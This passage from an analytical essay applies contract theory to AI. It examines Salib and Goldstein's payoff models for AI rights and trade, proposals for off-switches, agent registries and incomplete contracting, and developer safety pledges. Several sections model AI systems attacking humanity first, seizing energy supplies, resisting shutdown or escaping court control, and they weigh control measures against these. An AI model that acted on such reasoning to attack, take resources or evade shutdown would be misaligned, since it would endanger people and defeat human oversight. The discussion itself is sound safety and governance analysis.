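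The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally increase the number of trades required. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If *w* is the weight each side gives to the next trade relative to the present one, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. For a perfectly patient party, the chance that the relationship will end must therefore be below 0.06 percent at each trade. The threshold for *w* falls as the trades become more valuable, to 0.94 if each is worth 300.

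Their model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much the attacker has already earned by trading. But a party deciding whether to attack today has reason to consider only what it can still gain. If an AI system expects just 1,000 more trades, those trades are worth 3,000 to it, while attacking a peaceful humanity is worth 5,000. People who foresee this have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on there being no fixed last round, but a date by which human labour would become worthless to AI systems would have much the same effect as a fixed last round.

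Even when trade is worth more than attacking, the parties face an assurance game. If long-run trade is worth *V*, each side does better by trading only if the chance that the other will also trade is above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). After 1,667 trades *V* is 5,001, so each side would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. With 2,000 trades the threshold falls to 50 percent, and with 5,000 to about 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems, because giving up that advantage would show that people meant to cooperate.

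Salib and Goldstein also think trade could continue long after AI systems surpass people at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 than to lose $500 in fees. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. They do need energy, however, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

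The lawyer example assumes she can't force the accountant to work. An AI system that could force people to maintain its servers would have reason to keep those people alive, but not to pay them. Salib and Goldstein point out that conflict kills workers and destroys resources. This is true of most wars, but Gauthier faced the same difficulty with masters who could get nearly as much work through threats as through wages.

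### Would people keep the bargain?

People might also break the bargain. If they did, humanity as a whole would lose the gains from trade, but a company that confiscated an AI system's earnings would keep the money, while everyone would share the risk of retaliation. Courts could stop the company as long as the government wanted them to. But a government might prefer to keep its own AI systems as property and let other countries pay theirs, and no court could easily stop it.

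Salib and Goldstein try to reassure readers who worry that AI rights would be hard to take back. They argue that if some AI systems did something terrifying, people would probably unite against sharing the world with AI systems, and the rights wouldn't stop them. This makes the rights safer to grant, but it also makes them less valuable to a law-abiding system, which would have to consider that people might shut it down because of what another system had done.

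*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) offers a partial remedy, arguing that the law could allow people to shut down a system that has rights, provided they balance those rights against the rights of others and follow due process. A system that expects to be shut down only for its own misconduct has less reason to attack first than one whose owner can replace it at will. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people may be able to take a system offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so its rights may seldom conflict with safety. Both proposals make it easier for people to keep their side of the bargain, but they do less to explain why a system would keep its side once nobody could switch it off.

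*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) and of the computing resources they need, and asks why a superintelligent system would then stay loyal. One of its answers is that AI systems would need the contract to protect them from each other. This is close to Hobbes's reason for obeying a sovereign, and may well be a good reason for AI systems to keep a contract. But they could leave people out of it, just as the workers in the earlier example could have excluded those who couldn't contribute from their sick fund.

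### Contracts that bind an agent's owner

An AI agent can carry out an agreement without having any rights of its own. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. While the agent was running, software would check its acts against a machine-readable contract. A clause in the contract could incorporate the statutes and court decisions in force at the time, and the agent's authority would be revocable.

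Blycha and colleagues want to close what they call the legal attribution gap. Existing protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. If one shipowner's agent promises to buy oil from another shipowner's agent and then doesn't, the second owner needs to know whom to sue. If a register identifies the first owner, he has reason to supervise his agent, because he could lose money. The compliance problem then concerns the owners, whom courts already know how to deal with. But registration doesn't help with unregistered agents, and Blycha and colleagues warn that those capable of copying themselves could contribute to broad economic instability.

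A registered agent can still go wrong if nobody wrote down the right terms. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019) compare the objective that designers give an AI system to a contract between an employer and a worker. Such contracts are always incomplete, because people can't foresee every situation or describe each one precisely. If a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room but forgets to mention a vase in its path, the robot may knock the vase over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round it, because law and custom supply terms that her contract leaves out, and she roughly knows what they are.

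Blycha and colleagues' legal clause could supply some of the missing terms, but statutes don't cover most of what a considerate worker knows about avoiding damage to things like vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build systems that can fill gaps in their instructions as people do, by drawing on the norms around them. If they are right, a contract can't be the only source of an agent's norms. Two shipowners who write terms for their agents also depend on norms that neither of them wrote or agreed to.

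### Promises by developers

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
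- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process.

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

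The accord seems to have the structure of a compliance problem, although none of these reports describes it as one. As in Gauthier's example of the public good, each company bears the whole cost of its own controls but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it may do better by skimping on them whatever the others do.

Audits could change this, although a company that chooses its own auditor may be able to find a lenient one. The accord also asks for "robust" controls, a term so vague that a company could do little and still not clearly break its promise. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. The prospect of stricter laws gives the companies a collective reason to behave well, but each may hope that the others' good behaviour will be enough to prevent those laws.

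Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A natural interpretation is that this is a compliance problem. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden, and may not make anyone much safer if its competitors carry on. Even one of Gauthier's constrained maximizers might not pause if it expected them to carry on. But some people may have relied on the pledge, such as employees who joined the company because of it. Murphy's principle about inviting others to rely on us would then require the company to do what it could to protect them from losses caused by the change. Announcing the change is better than breaking the pledge in secret, but a person who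 makes a promise usually can't release herself from it.

Lawsuits may give companies more reason to live up to such statements. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. But if courts penalize companies for failing to live up to what they say about safety, companies will also have more reason to make vague commitments or none.

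### If people become the weaker party

Salib and Goldstein use another example to explain why even enemies can prefer peace. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent. The same calculation gives very different terms when AI systems are more likely to win:

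| AI systems' chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | People's share in a peaceful division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 80% | 10% | 18% to 28% |
| 95% | 2% | 4.9% to 6.9% |

In the last row, peace is still better for both sides, but people would keep less than 7 percent of the resources. Rawls objected to this kind of division by threat advantage, and self-interest gives AI systems no reason to offer more. If people's work remained valuable to the AI systems, the gains from trade would improve these terms for people.

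Salib and Goldstein suggest several ways to preserve people's bargaining position. The law could forbid AI systems to get better at tasks where people still have an advantage, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. Such duties would be hard to enforce against a system that already expects people to shut it down, but a system that owns property could lose it as a penalty. Salib and Goldstein recommend basing penalties on how much a breach helps the system become ungovernable, rather than on how much harm it has done so far. This would deter small steps better than large ones, because a system that could escape the reach of the courts with a single breach would never face the penalty.

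People could also rely on threats. Salib and Goldstein mention a device that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems seized power. Losing that production might harm AI systems far more than people. Because the device would be automatic, the threat would remain credible even if the survivors had no reason to carry it out, but the device would be dangerous if it went off by mistake.

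These measures protect people only as long as they can offer or threaten something. The impartiality objection to Gauthier was that his theory doesn't protect people who can do neither, and if AI systems became powerful enough, that could include every human. People's objections would still count under Scanlon's test, but that would help only if the systems responded to objections from people who couldn't hurt them.

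Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal for systems that may not respond this way. In their model, granting rights at worst delays a war that would otherwise start immediately, though they accept that a later war could be harder for people to win. The delay would be most valuable if people used it to build AI systems that treat humans decently even when the systems need nothing from them.
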